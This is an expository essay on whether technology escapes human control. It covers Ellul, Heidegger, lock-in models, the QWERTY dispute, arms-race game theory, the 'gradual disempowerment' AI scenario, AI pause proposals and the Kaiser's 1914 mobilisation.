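Jacques Ellul, who taught law at Bordeaux, used "technique" to mean all rational, efficient methods in every field, of which machines are only a part. Filing systems and advertising campaigns are also technique. *Technique and Control* (Elwell, 2026) divides technique into physical technology, organisation and a goal-oriented way of thinking.

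In *The Technological Society*, Ellul (1954) distinguishes modern technique from the methods people have always had. In his example, an African swordsmith settles on the shape of a blade without calculation, while a scholar who later tabulates the efficiency of different swords compares the alternatives deliberately. For Ellul, modern technique begins when people make such comparisons everywhere, looking for the "one best means" of doing each thing. Specialists then make the decisions, since only they can do the calculations.

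He thought modern technique had several marks. Some of the cases that follow are more recent than his book.

The first mark is that the choice of method becomes automatic. Ellul compares it to asking whether three or four is larger, where nobody's preferences matter. For example, in the mid-1980s surgeons removed gallbladders through a long cut in the abdomen. By 1992 they did about 80% of American removals through a few small holes, because patients went home days earlier.

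Technique also grows by itself, which Ellul calls self-augmentation. Email made advertising almost free, so people sent huge amounts of junk mail. Engineers wrote filters to block it, the senders began to disguise their messages, and the engineers built filters that learn. Each step addressed a problem that an earlier step had created, and nobody planned the series. Ellul thought this growth was irreversible and that it tended to accelerate, since each new method can combine with many existing ones.

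He used "the unity of technique" to mean that people cannot keep the good parts of technique and discard the bad. In his example, citizens want the police to catch criminals and leave everyone else alone, but the police can be sure of catching criminals only if they watch everybody.

Technique is universal in that it spreads to every country and every activity. A pilot landing in Lima follows much the same procedures as one landing in Osaka. Ellul says there is even a technique of friendship.

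Finally, technique is autonomous, because people judge it only by whether it works and not by moral or political standards. In 1949 Robert Oppenheimer and other advisers to the American government opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, partly on moral grounds. Two years later Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that would work, and Oppenheimer dropped his opposition. He told a hearing in 1954 that the new programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". The case is good evidence that a technical success can lead someone to drop a moral objection. It is weak evidence that the bomb had escaped politics, because President Truman had ordered the work to continue in 1950 for fear of the Soviet Union.

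Ellul inferred that there can be "no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy". Technique is autonomous when efficiency alone determines what happens. A free person may decide on other grounds, such as loyalty or taste, and whenever she does, the result is less efficient than it could have been. Her freedom is therefore a source of error, and a rational organisation will either train her out of it or arrange the work so that her decisions make no difference. Ellul compares a person in such a system to a slug that starts a slot machine and has no part in what follows.

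This is right about any single decision, because efficiency and loyalty cannot both be the deciding criterion. But a society makes many decisions and can use different criteria for different ones. A town can let engineers decide how to build a bridge and hold a vote on whether to build one. Ellul would answer that this division cannot last, because traffic forecasts will soon settle the vote as well. His inference therefore holds only if technique is unified and universal. If efficiency does not decide everything, people can be free in the parts of life where it doesn't.

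### Heidegger and the river as stock

Heidegger thought that people who want to regain control of technology have misunderstood the danger. In *Totalitarian Technics*, Brosnahan (2025) summarises his view that modern technology is a way in which things reveal themselves to people as stock that is calculable, controllable and available. Heidegger called this way of revealing *Gestell*, usually translated as "enframing", and called the stock "standing-reserve".

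Heidegger's best-known example is the Rhine. A hydroelectric plant turns the river into a supplier of water pressure, whereas an old wooden bridge joins the banks and leaves the river as it was. He says the Rhine remains a river in a landscape only as something the holiday industry keeps ready for tour groups. People become stock too, as the phrase "human resources" suggests.

For Heidegger, then, better control is part of the problem. To control a river, engineers have to measure it, predict its flow and have the water ready when somebody wants it, which means treating the river as stock. A ministry that shared the water fairly between turbines, farms and canoeists would treat it as stock more thoroughly than a careless ministry would. People who try to master technology itself take the same attitude toward technology. Ellul feared a world that nobody could direct, whereas Heidegger's worst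 case would be a perfectly ordered world, with every river and worker available on demand.

Heidegger doesn't claim that anything has escaped its makers. His view also gives little guidance about managing rivers, since people living below a dam care a great deal whether its operators are wise or careless. He could reply that he was asking what all ministries overlook, not ranking them.

He also denied that enframing is something people do, or can end just by deciding to, though he didn't think it forced them to push on blindly. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament recognised another river, the Whanganui, as a legal person and a living whole, which is how the local Māori had long regarded it. So at least one modern state has officially adopted a different way of seeing a river, although a power scheme still diverts water from the Whanganui's headwaters to turbines.

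### Reverse adaptation

Winner uses the term "reverse adaptation" for adjusting human ends to fit the available means. In passages reprinted by Mars Hill Audio, he says it begins when people assume they already know their ends, so they stop discussing them and put all their effort into finding better means. Eventually, the standards for judging the means, such as speed and efficiency, are the only standards anyone uses.

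Suppose a town wants its children to read well and enjoy it, and introduces a short test to find the ones who need help. Of 100 children, 55 pass, 15 just miss the pass mark, and 30 are far below it. The school has 300 hours of extra teaching available. Each child who just missed needs 10 hours to pass, and each child far below the mark needs 40.

| How the school uses the 300 hours | Near misses who now pass | Weakest readers who now pass | Pass rate |
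|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest readers first | 0 | 7 | 62% |
| Near misses first | 15 | 3 | 73% |

Once the town publishes pass rates, the school has a reason to start with the pupils who narrowly fail, although the town introduced the test mainly to help the weakest readers. The American sociologist Jennifer Booher-Jennings found much the same thing at a Texas primary school in the early 2000s, where teachers concentrated on "bubble kids" just below the pass mark.

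So far the town has only set a bad target, and a teacher can still resent it while complying. Reverse adaptation comes later, when people change their minds about what reading is for. Parents choose schools by their pass rates. The school drops its library hour because nobody can show it raises scores, and new teachers take "a good reader" to mean a child who quickly answers questions about short passages.

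The town council could abolish the test at its next meeting, and it has all the figures. It still has the kind of control that Goethe's apprentice and the owner of Wiener's bottle factory lacked. But it now judges the test by the scores, so it sees nothing to correct.

Not every change of this sort is a loss. Before cameras, nobody wanted snapshots of their children, and few people regret wanting them now. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the people who set the original aim would accept the new one if they could see what they had gained and given up. Parents who wanted their children to enjoy reading probably would not accept test scores as the new aim.

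Brosnahan worries about something similar in medicine. AI scribes record and summarise conversations between doctors and patients, and their promoters say they will give doctors more time for the patient in front of them. He warns that hospitals may use the saved time to see more patients and collect more data. He argues this without measurements, but a hospital could check by comparing the length of its appointments before and after adopting scribes.

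### Whether technique chooses anything

The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in his foreword to the English edition of Ellul's book that, for Ellul, technique produces its effects although "no one wills it". The standard objection is that this treats an abstraction as an agent. On this view, surgeons chose the new gallbladder operation and Truman chose the bomb, and "technique" is only a name for something their choices had in common. Ellul admits that speaking of "Technique with a capital T" is clumsy but insists that the word refers to something real.

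The objection is strongest where people's ends differ. To show how widely the search for efficient means has spread, Ellul lists shaving, the Normandy landings and the cremation of thousands of deportees. All three may involve efficient methods, but the Nazis burned bodies because they had decided to murder people, and they did not reach that decision by studying efficiency.

Even in ordinary cases, a method is efficient only relative to an aim. When surgeons took up the new gallbladder operation, they sent patients home sooner but at first injured the bile duct more often. Which operation was better depended on how much a short stay mattered compared with a rare, serious injury. Somebody had to decide what to count, so the choice was not quite like the one between three and four.

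Ellul's best reply is that he never denied that people choose. Autonomies' *Jacques Ellul* (2023) says that people build and run the system but are themselves inside it. Their schools and employers have taught them what to count, and they mostly count what they can measure. Like Butler's engine driver, they do as they please, and anyone who knows their situation can predict what they will choose.

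On this reading, "technique chooses" means that the next step depends much more on what is already technically possible than on who takes it. Cases of independent invention support this. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the American patent office. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. If Bell had not invented the telephone, someone else would have. But this evidence concerns who invents things, and a society may still be able to decide what to do with an invention once it exists.

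*Niklas Luhmann and Jacques Ellul on the Autonomy of Technology* (Lovasz, 2023) defends Ellul with the ideas of the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Luhmann described the economy as a system of payments, in which each payment makes further payments possible. Lovasz argues that technology too is a self-referential system, independent of human beings and of the other systems in society. Such a system needs no will, much as English speakers build each change to the language on earlier ones, though nobody decided that "thou" should go out of use.

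This answers the charge that Ellul imagined a giant mind, but it supports less than he claimed. Nobody directs English, but it would be odd to say that English directs itself. Directing something usually includes noticing when it has gone wrong and correcting it, as a thermostat does when a room is too cold. According to the International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique*, technique as a whole cannot yet control its errors or modify itself in response to them, though it may be acquiring the ability. If the society is right, it is better to say that nobody directs technology as a whole than that technology directs itself.

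### Refusals and reversals

Ellul himself gives one of the best examples of refusal. He says that the Greeks, in their golden age of science, could have worked out its practical uses but did not want to. They valued self-control and contemplation, and distrusted technical activity as a form of brute force. He adds that they looked down on manual labour because slaves did it, so the people who refused better tools were mostly not the people who would have used them. Ellul would not count this against his thesis, which is about modern technique, but it does show that technique has not always been dominant.

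Modern societies have refused technologies too. In 1973 the United States banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land because of the noise. Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, made its last flight in 2003, and airline passengers now cross the Atlantic more slowly than they could in the late 1970s. Ellul could reply that Concorde used far too much fuel per passenger, so efficiency still decided the outcome. He could add that the ban would last only until engineering improved. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to repeal it, now that designers think they can make the sonic boom quieter.

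Germany's nuclear exit is harder to explain by efficiency. The country closed its last three reactors in April 2023, after decades of protest, although they were working well. Ellul would answer that Germany gave up one technology but kept technique, since engineers and planners went on supplying the same electricity by other methods. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* reports that he made this distinction in an essay for a conference on technology. He thought people may be able to govern individual technologies, although technology as a whole has outgrown their control.

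The Old Order Amish, a Christian group in North America, are the most awkward case for Ellul. They consider devices one at a time and ask what each would do to family and neighbours. Many communities allow a telephone in a shed by the lane but not in the house, where it might replace visits. They know that a telephone in the kitchen would be more efficient. There are about 400,000 Amish, and their numbers double roughly every twenty years. They do depend on hospitals and steel mills run by other people, as Ellul could point out, but he wrote that no human activity today escapes the technical imperative, and the Amish have kept many activities away from it. They show that people can refuse a technology if they accept the disadvantages and have neighbours willing to refuse it with them.

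### Whether anything could refute the thesis

Ellul's answer about Germany can be stretched to cover almost anything. A government that bans a machine needs inspectors, measurements and forms, all of which are technique. If adopting a machine and banning it both confirm the thesis, then the thesis is true by definition and predicts nothing.

Elwell says that academics commonly accuse Ellul of determinism, but he thinks Ellul's theory has held up well over the past sixty years. He points to the growth of large organisations and of their tools for influencing people, such as advertising and online tracking. That growth is real but, as Elwell explains, the German sociologist Max Weber had described the spread of bureaucracy and goal-oriented thinking half a century before Ellul, and one can accept Weber's account without believing that technique is autonomous, so this growth doesn't show whether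 it is.

A defender could turn Ellul's claim into a prediction that societies which know of a more efficient method and can afford it will rarely refuse it on other grounds, and will do so less often over time. A historian could test this by listing such methods and counting how many of them a rich country rejected or gave up, and for how long. She would have to define efficiency beforehand, for instance as cost per passenger mile. Otherwise she could label whichever method was adopted as the efficient one, and no evidence could refute the prediction.

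In *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, Hanks and Hanks distinguish three theses in Ellul's work: that technology is autonomous, that it determines society, and that much of it is a bluff. He argued the last in a late book, claiming that talk about technology promises far more than technology delivers. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that the best method is chosen automatically. If people buy a system because its promoters exaggerated, its actual efficiency did not determine the choice. Ellul could answer that the buyers believed it was efficient, and that efficiency is the only argument that still persuades them. That may be so, but then the choice depends heavily on who gets to tell them what is efficient.

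## How a course can be set without anyone choosing it

When mine owners each want to save coal, one design of pumping engine can spread across a country without any of them intending it. That does little harm, because most owners prefer that engine. Other processes can leave people with a technology that half of them like less than the alternative, or that none of them wanted. In these processes, people make decisions for ordinary reasons, and each decision changes what is sensible for the next person to do. This can happen without machines that have wills or a "technique" that chooses.

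### Arthur's model of lock-in

Many technologies improve as more people use them. Engineers learn from faults, shops stock spare parts, and new users can ask old ones for help. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur showed that such a technology can take over a market through a run of luck.

In his model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time, choose A or B, and keep what they chose. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose a buyer gets 10 from the technology she prefers and 8 from the other, plus 0.5 for every earlier buyer who chose the same one. If *a* earlier buyers chose A and *b* chose B, the payoffs are:

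| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer who prefers A | 10 + 0.5*a* | 8 + 0.5*b* |
| Buyer who prefers B | 8 + 0.5*a* | 10 + 0.5*b* |

A buyer who prefers B will choose A anyway if

8 + 0.5*a* > 10 + 0.5*b*

which is the same as

*a* − *b* > (10 − 8) ÷ 0.5 = 4

Only A's lead over B affects the next buyer's choice, however many people have already bought. A buyer who prefers B chooses A once that lead is greater than the difference between her two base payoffs divided by the gain from each earlier buyer. Here that threshold is four, so she is indifferent when A is four buyers ahead and chooses A when it is five ahead. Her purchase increases the lead to six, and every later buyer also chooses A. B locks in the same way if it gets five ahead first.

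Lock-in takes 25 buyers on average, if indifferent buyers follow their natural preference. Until then, the lead goes up or down by one with equal probability, like a running count of heads minus tails. From a lead of *d*, the square of the lead becomes either (*d* + 1)² or (*d* − 1)², and the average of these is *d*² + 1. The squared lead therefore grows by one per buyer on average, and at lock-in it is 5² = 25. (If indifferent buyers toss a coin, the average is about 20.)

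Early buyers can influence which technology wins. When A is *d* ahead, its chance of winning is (5 + *d*) ÷ 10, so if the first buyer chooses A, its chance rises from 50% to 60%. Even an observer who knew every payoff could not predict the winner without knowing the order in which buyers would arrive. In an early version of the article, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagined an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time, with no rule about which side of the road to use. Before long they all drive on the same side, and a chance event, such as a dog running into the road at the right moment, may have determined which side.

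With the payoffs in the table, neither technology is better overall, so lock-in disappoints only the buyers who preferred the technology that lost. But a market can lock in a technology that is worse for nearly everyone. Suppose all buyers are alike, and to each of them A is worth 10 plus 0.1 for each earlier user, while B is worth 8 plus 0.5 for each earlier user. The first buyer chooses A, because 10 is more than 8, and so does everyone after her. The twenty-first buyer gets 12 from A, but would have got 18 from B if the first twenty had chosen it.

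A government could have tipped this market towards B at the start by making up the difference for the first few buyers, at a total cost of slightly more than 5. The same policy would have cost about 18 after 20 people had bought A, and about 150 after 100 had. Arthur concluded that the timing of a subsidy matters greatly when technologies improve with use. A subsidy is cheapest before anyone has used B, but nobody knows then that B will improve faster.

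Not every technology locks in. Good sites for dams run out, so hydroelectric power gets more expensive as its use grows, and it shares the market with other sources. If the gains from extra users level off, two rivals may both survive. Arthur also assumed that buyers cannot wait and that nobody owns either technology. A company that owned B could give it away to the first buyers, and if B then won, the company would have chosen the outcome.

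People can also leave a locked-in technology if they do it together. *Path Dependence* explains that a railway benefits from using the same gauge (the distance between the rails) as its neighbours, so a line that changes alone loses its connections. Most railways in the American South used a wider gauge than the rest of the country until 1886, when the companies agreed on a date and workmen moved one rail inwards on more than 11,000 miles of track over two days. Sweden's government switched the whole country from driving on the left to driving on the right on a Sunday morning in September 1967. No driver could safely have switched alone, so lock-in had taken control away from individuals, but the government still had it.

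### The dispute over QWERTY

Arthur suspected that steam cars might have turned out as good as petrol cars if engineers had put as much work into them. Nobody can check, because engineers did not do that work. Claims that a market settled on the worse technology are usually hard to test for this reason. Keyboards are an exception, since anyone can time typists on two layouts.

The economic historian Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, made the standard QWERTY keyboard the most famous example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, first arranged the letters in roughly alphabetical order, but the metal typebars tended to jam when a typist struck certain keys in quick succession. He rearranged the letters to reduce jamming, and in 1873 the arms manufacturer Remington took over production. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000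 QWERTY machines, and rival machines with other layouts were appearing. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, even though newer mechanisms had removed the original reason for it.

David gave three conditions for this outcome.

- A typewriter and a typist are useful to each other only if the typist knows that machine's layout.
- Each office that bought a QWERTY machine gave typists a reason to learn QWERTY, and each typist who learned it gave offices a reason to buy one.
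- Typists could not easily unlearn a layout, whereas manufacturers could cheaply change the keys, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists.

He concluded that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". His evidence included wartime experiments by the US Navy with a layout that August Dvorak, a University of Washington professor, had patented in the 1930s. According to the Navy, typists who switched became fast enough to repay the cost of retraining within ten days.

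Two other economists, Liebowitz and Margolis, replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse. In a shorter version, *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), they discuss the Navy's report on an experiment in which 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout improved by 75%, while 18 who got extra practice on QWERTY improved by 28%. But the report measured the two groups differently. It compared the Dvorak typists' first and last tests, but used the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY typists. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement almost in half. They also report that Dvorak, who owned the patent, had run the experiment himself as a naval officer.

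In a more careful government study in the 1950s, the director, Earle Strong, retrained ten typists on Dvorak, and they needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. He then trained them further alongside ten QWERTY typists of matching skill, and the QWERTY typists improved faster. *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited* (West, 1998) reports a later test in which eight experienced typists typed common pairs of letters 4% faster on Dvorak.

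If West's figure held for ordinary typing, a typist who spent 100 hours retraining would have to type for about 2,500 hours to save that much time, which is more than a year of full-time work. Most people would reasonably stay with QWERTY, and a beginner would gain little by learning anything else. The web page *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* still gives QWERTY as a case in which the market locked in an inferior technology. QWERTY may be very slightly inferior on this evidence, but it is a poor example of serious harm.

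Liebowitz and Margolis go too far when they infer from the failure of rival keyboards that the rivals had no real advantage. That inference assumes that a better keyboard would have won, which David denied. Their experimental evidence is much stronger than this argument.

Chance may also have had less to do with QWERTY's start than David thought. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) argues that Sholes arranged the letters so that neighbouring typebars carried pairs that seldom occur together in English. In a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain, letters on neighbouring typebars occur together 146 times with QWERTY, but would do so 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout on the same machine. Sholes therefore chose well for his own typewriter, but neither he nor anyone else was choosing for people with laptops. The layout reached them because millions of typists and employers each adapted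 to what the others were using.

### Momentum

Arthur's buyers have no stake in a technology except what they get from using it. Thomas Hughes, an American historian of technology, studied people whose jobs, savings and reputations came to depend on a technology, and he called the result momentum. As FreedomLab's *Technological momentum* summarises it, people can steer a young, flexible system, but over time this becomes almost impossible.

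One of his earliest cases was the German chemical industry. Before the First World War, BASF learned to make ammonia from hydrogen and nitrogen at very high pressure. The war created a huge demand for ammonia, which goes into explosives as well as fertiliser, and BASF built enormous plants and trained many engineers to run them. When the war ended, the company had more equipment and skill than it needed, so its engineers looked for other uses for high-pressure hydrogen. They made methanol, then petrol from coal. The petrol cost far more than petrol from oil wells, and by 1933 IG Farben, the combine that BASF had joined, badly needed a customer. That December the new Nazi government, which wanted fuel that an enemy could not cut off, agreed to guarantee a price.

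No engineer at BASF in 1913 was planning to supply Hitler. Each step was a reasonable use of what the previous step had left behind. Momentum explains why the directors were tempted to sign the contract, but they could still have closed the petrol plant and accepted the loss.

Hughes rejected the idea of technology as a juggernaut. *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, in American Heritage, reports one of his counterexamples, that worried town councils in Victorian England delayed electrification for many years. *Momentum*, an essay on Feenberg's website, takes a similar middle position, that technology depends on people's choices but people are not free to make whatever they please. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, Hughes (1991) advised anyone who wants to direct technological change to master its politics and economics as well as its engineering.

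Momentum can also weaken. In 1970, American car makers had factories, dealers and customers suited to large cars that used a lot of fuel. After the oil embargo of 1973, Congress required them to roughly double the average fuel economy of their new cars by 1985, and they complained but retooled. Nobody had thought the industry was out of control in the way a runaway train is, yet it took a foreign embargo and a federal law to change its direction.

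### Choices that people can correct

Collingridge's dilemma of control is that a technology's harms may become visible only once it has momentum. Genus and Stirling complain that many more people cite the dilemma than engage with the rest of his work, including his remedy of making decisions that are easy to correct. In practice, this means keeping several alternatives going even when one looks best, which Collingridge admitted usually costs more at the outset.

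An invented example shows when flexibility is worth paying extra for. A region expects to need ten units of electricity. One large power station would supply all ten for £100 million, but the region would have to pay for it all before knowing whether the forecast was right. Ten small stations would cost £12 million each, and the region could build them one at a time. If the forecast is right, the small stations cost £120 million, which is £20 million more than the large one. If the region needs only half as much electricity, it can stop after five small stations and spend £60 million, which is £40 million less than the large one. The small stations are cheaper on average if the chance of this lower demand is more than one in three.

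Croy objected that people often cannot estimate the cost of correcting a mistake they have not yet imagined. The example answers this in part. Planners don't need to know the exact chance that their forecast is wrong, only whether it is above one in three, and they may be able to judge that from the record of past forecasts. The remedy helps much less against harms of an unknown kind. A second difficulty is that some effects appear only once people use a technology on a large scale, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes. A thousand cars running on leaded petrol would not have revealed the effects that hundreds of millions did, so a cautious trial might have given no warning.

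Some people cannot be cautious without giving a rival an advantage. Collingridge listed competition as a cause of inflexibility. His example was the MIRV, a set of warheads that one missile carries and sends to separate targets. The United States deployed MIRVs in 1970, partly for fear of Soviet missile defences, and the Soviet Union followed within a few years. Each side then had more reason to fear a surprise attack, since one missile could destroy several of the enemy's on the ground. In 1974 Henry Kissinger, who had been the president's national security adviser when the decision was made, said he wished he had thought more carefully about the implications of a world with MIRVs.

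### Rivals who get what neither wants

Suppose two rival states, A and B, can each build a new weapon or hold back. In each cell of the table, the first number is how well A does and the second is how well B does.

| | State B holds back | State B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **State A builds** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two governments, A and B, are each deciding whether to build a weapon, and higher numbers mean better outcomes. If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 0 by holding back. So A does better by building, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both build and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both governments understand the weapon and control it perfectly, so neither better information nor a better off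 switch would help.

An agreement with inspectors might help, because it can penalize building. If a state that builds can expect to lose 1.5, then building alone brings it only 2.5, so neither state wants to go first. But if one state builds, the other still gets 0.5 by building and nothing by holding back. Both states holding back and both states building can therefore each last, and the result depends on what each government expects of the other. Holding back is better whatever the other state does only if the expected penalty is greater than 2.

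In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that rivalry of this kind could explain much of what people mean when they say that technology follows its own course. He treated technology's autonomy and its effect on society as matters of degree, and thought that determinists and their critics may both be right at different scales. A historian who spends years in one company's archives will find people arguing and changing their minds, while one who compares whole civilisations over a thousand years will see most of them take up farming, metal weapons and writing.

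Dafoe called his mechanism military-economic adaptationism. A society that adopts a technology which makes it richer or better at war can conquer its neighbours or drive their goods out of the market. The neighbours copy it or decline. After enough rounds, the technologies that bring power are nearly everywhere, even if the people who adopted them disliked their effects on daily life. No government needs to work out the payoffs, because the ones that choose badly tend to disappear. Rivalry therefore selects the societies that have adopted the machines, unlike in Butler's account, where people select the machines that suit them.

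### Japan and the gun

Japan is the most famous apparent exception to this rule. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns there in 1543, Japanese smiths soon made them in large numbers, and in 1575 massed gunners helped the warlord Oda Nobunaga win the battle of Nagashino. Then, according to Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the country returned to the sword. The Tokugawa family, which had won the civil wars, brought gunmakers under government control from 1607 and gave them few orders. Perrin thought this succeeded partly because the dominant samurai resented a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained swordsman.

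If Dafoe is right, a society can neglect a powerful weapon only while it has no rival able to take advantage. The timing fits fairly well. The Tokugawa had defeated their rivals at home, and no foreign power was in a position to invade. That changed in 1853, when American warships under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived to demand that Japan open its ports. Japanese domains hurried to buy foreign guns. In 1868 two of them, Satsuma and Chōshū, led the overthrow of the Tokugawa government with armies carrying imported rifles.

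However, historians have objected that Japan never gave up the gun. Lords kept guns in their armouries, and the historian David Howell has described how common they were in farming villages, where people used them to scare off boar and deer. War mostly stopped, and with it the effort to improve guns. A country at peace would have little reason to pay for better weapons, even if its swordsmen had liked them. We can therefore learn little from this case about whether a society can refuse a technology on principle. It is better evidence that an arms race can stop when one party wins and governs everyone.

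Japan's case also shows how long Dafoe's long run can be. More than two centuries passed before Perry came, and a Japanese family could have lived through eight or nine generations without seeing a battle. Even if someone had correctly told them that rivalry makes better guns inevitable, it would not have mattered to them.

A fair test of the theory needs a case in which the rival was obviously dangerous, because a defender could otherwise explain away any refusal by saying that the rivals were not strong enough. In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against them three years later and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The United States went without these weapons while its main rival built them, and it did not lose the Cold War. It had nuclear weapons, so biological ones would have added little to its power.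 Rivalry forces a technology on people only if going without it is a serious disadvantage, and someone has to show that for each technology.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, applies several of these mechanisms to AI. The paper is not about a machine that seizes power.

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.
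2. AI will be able to do more and more of this work, often better and more cheaply.
3. A firm or government that insists on using people will fall behind competitors that do not.
4. So institutions will depend on people less and less, and will have less reason to serve them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises the result as a slow, effectively irreversible drift. People lose their jobs and their say in economic decisions, AI-generated material comes to dominate culture, and the state works efficiently without needing citizens to take part. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Nobody has to want the outcome, just as neither state in the payoff table wants to end up with 2.

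Oil-rich countries provide some evidence that governments serve people less when they need them less. Governments that live on oil revenue need less tax from their citizens, and political scientists have found that they tend to be less democratic. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil in 1969, and it kept them. This suggests that institutions that are already strong can outlast the dependence on citizens that helped to create them, at least for half a century.

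Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the scenario neglects how people would react. Its feedback loops all make matters worse, and hardly anyone in it fights back. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing riots of the 1830s, when farm labourers smashed threshing machines. In 2023 American screenwriters struck, partly over AI, and won limits on how studios may use it. He also doubts that AI will spread in the same way everywhere, because the European Union, China and the United States have different institutions. He expects resistance, and possibly violent conflict, to send countries down different paths.

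He is surely right that people will object, but it is less clear from his examples whether they will succeed. Soldiers put down the Luddites, and the machines stayed. The Swing rioters did better, because farmers in much of southern England were slow to bring the threshing machines back. The screenwriters won because the studios could not make programmes without them. A strike threatens to withdraw something the employer needs, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which employers and governments need less and less from people, which would gradually remove the kind of power behind past victories.

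Kulveit and colleagues do discuss revolt, as Jedlička acknowledges, but they expect security forces equipped with AI to contain it. Jedlička allows that events might follow their scenario for a long time before any revolt. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about timing. Resistance has a good chance of changing the course of AI if it comes while people can still stop work, withhold taxes or refuse to serve in the army, but it might not have that chance twenty years later. As with Collingridge's motor car, people may not be angry enough to resist until the effects are plain, and by then they may have lost most of their leverage.

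### Proposals to slow down or pause

Some campaigners want to act early by slowing the development of AI. The Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023, but no leading developer stopped work. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in Congress to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. The magazine Reason reported in November 2026 that Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, but neither ban is law.

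The payoff table helps explain why voluntary pauses fail and what a law could change. A company that stops alone loses customers and staff to the others, whatever its managers believe about the danger. A national law could penalize racing ahead for every company in the country, much as Congress made all the car makers change together. It would not bind companies abroad, so governments would also need an agreement and a way to check that the others kept it. The data centres that train the largest models are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a town. But if developers learn to train powerful models with far fewer chips, inspectors will learn less by counting chips.

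A pause would fit Collingridge's advice in one respect, since a country can usually end a pause more easily than it can withdraw a technology its economy depends on. A pause would also do some harm, for example by delaying treatments for people who are ill now. It would be of little use unless researchers used the time to learn something that helped them decide what to do next.

People's expectations may matter as much as their wishes. When the penalty for building a weapon is moderate, each state holds back if it trusts the other to do so and builds if it does not. A government convinced that nobody can stop AI will therefore race, and rivals that see this will race too. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that the belief that technology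 drives history has real consequences even if it is false. Jedlička points out that if enough people believe a dangerous threshold is close, they may instead organise to prevent anyone from crossing it. He calls this a "social singularity", an upheaval that people cause by anticipating a technology, which could come before the technology or instead of it.

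## Who answers for what large systems do

Two governments in an arms race can each command their own forces perfectly and still get a result that neither wants. It is often no easier to say who controls what happens inside a single army or power station, or who is to blame for it, even though somebody is usually in charge. That is true even when everyone follows orders and no machine has a will of its own.

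### The Kaiser's trains

At five in the afternoon on 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered the German army to mobilise. The plan was to defeat France first, by way of Belgium, and then turn on Russia. As Winner recounts, each of the forty army corps needed about 6,000 railway wagons, and the timetable specified how many axles would cross a given bridge in a given time. Minutes later, the German ambassador in London suggested by telegram that Britain would keep France neutral if Germany did not attack it. The Kaiser summoned Helmuth von Moltke, his chief of staff, and told him to send the whole army east instead. Moltke replied that it could not be done, because the arrangements had taken a year and without them the army would be an armed mob with no supplies.

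Winner concludes that the Kaiser knew how to start the mechanism but not how to stop it. He mentions evidence that the army could have changed its plan, but thinks this was no comfort to the Kaiser that day.

The best-known evidence comes from Hermann von Staabs, a former head of the army's railway department. He learned of Moltke's answer after the war and was so offended that he published a book in 1925 to refute it. He calculated that the railways could have put four of the seven armies in the east by 15 August, leaving three to defend the west. HistoryNet faults Moltke for not asking Staabs at the time, but Staabs had already left the department to command a division. His book does not prove that his successors could have redrawn the timetable overnight, since he had years to work on it and a reputation to defend. Moltke may well have been right by August 1914 that changing direction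 was dangerous, but he was largely responsible for the danger because in 1913 he had dropped the general staff's ready-made plan for a war against Russia alone.

Stopping the army was easier than turning it round. That evening the Kaiser overruled Moltke and ordered the nearest division to call off its entry into Luxembourg, scheduled for seven. One company had already seized a railway station, but half an hour later more soldiers drove up and told it there had been a mistake. Around eleven, the Kaiser learned that his ambassador had misunderstood the British, and he told Moltke to do what he liked. By the end of the next day, German troops had occupied all of Luxembourg.

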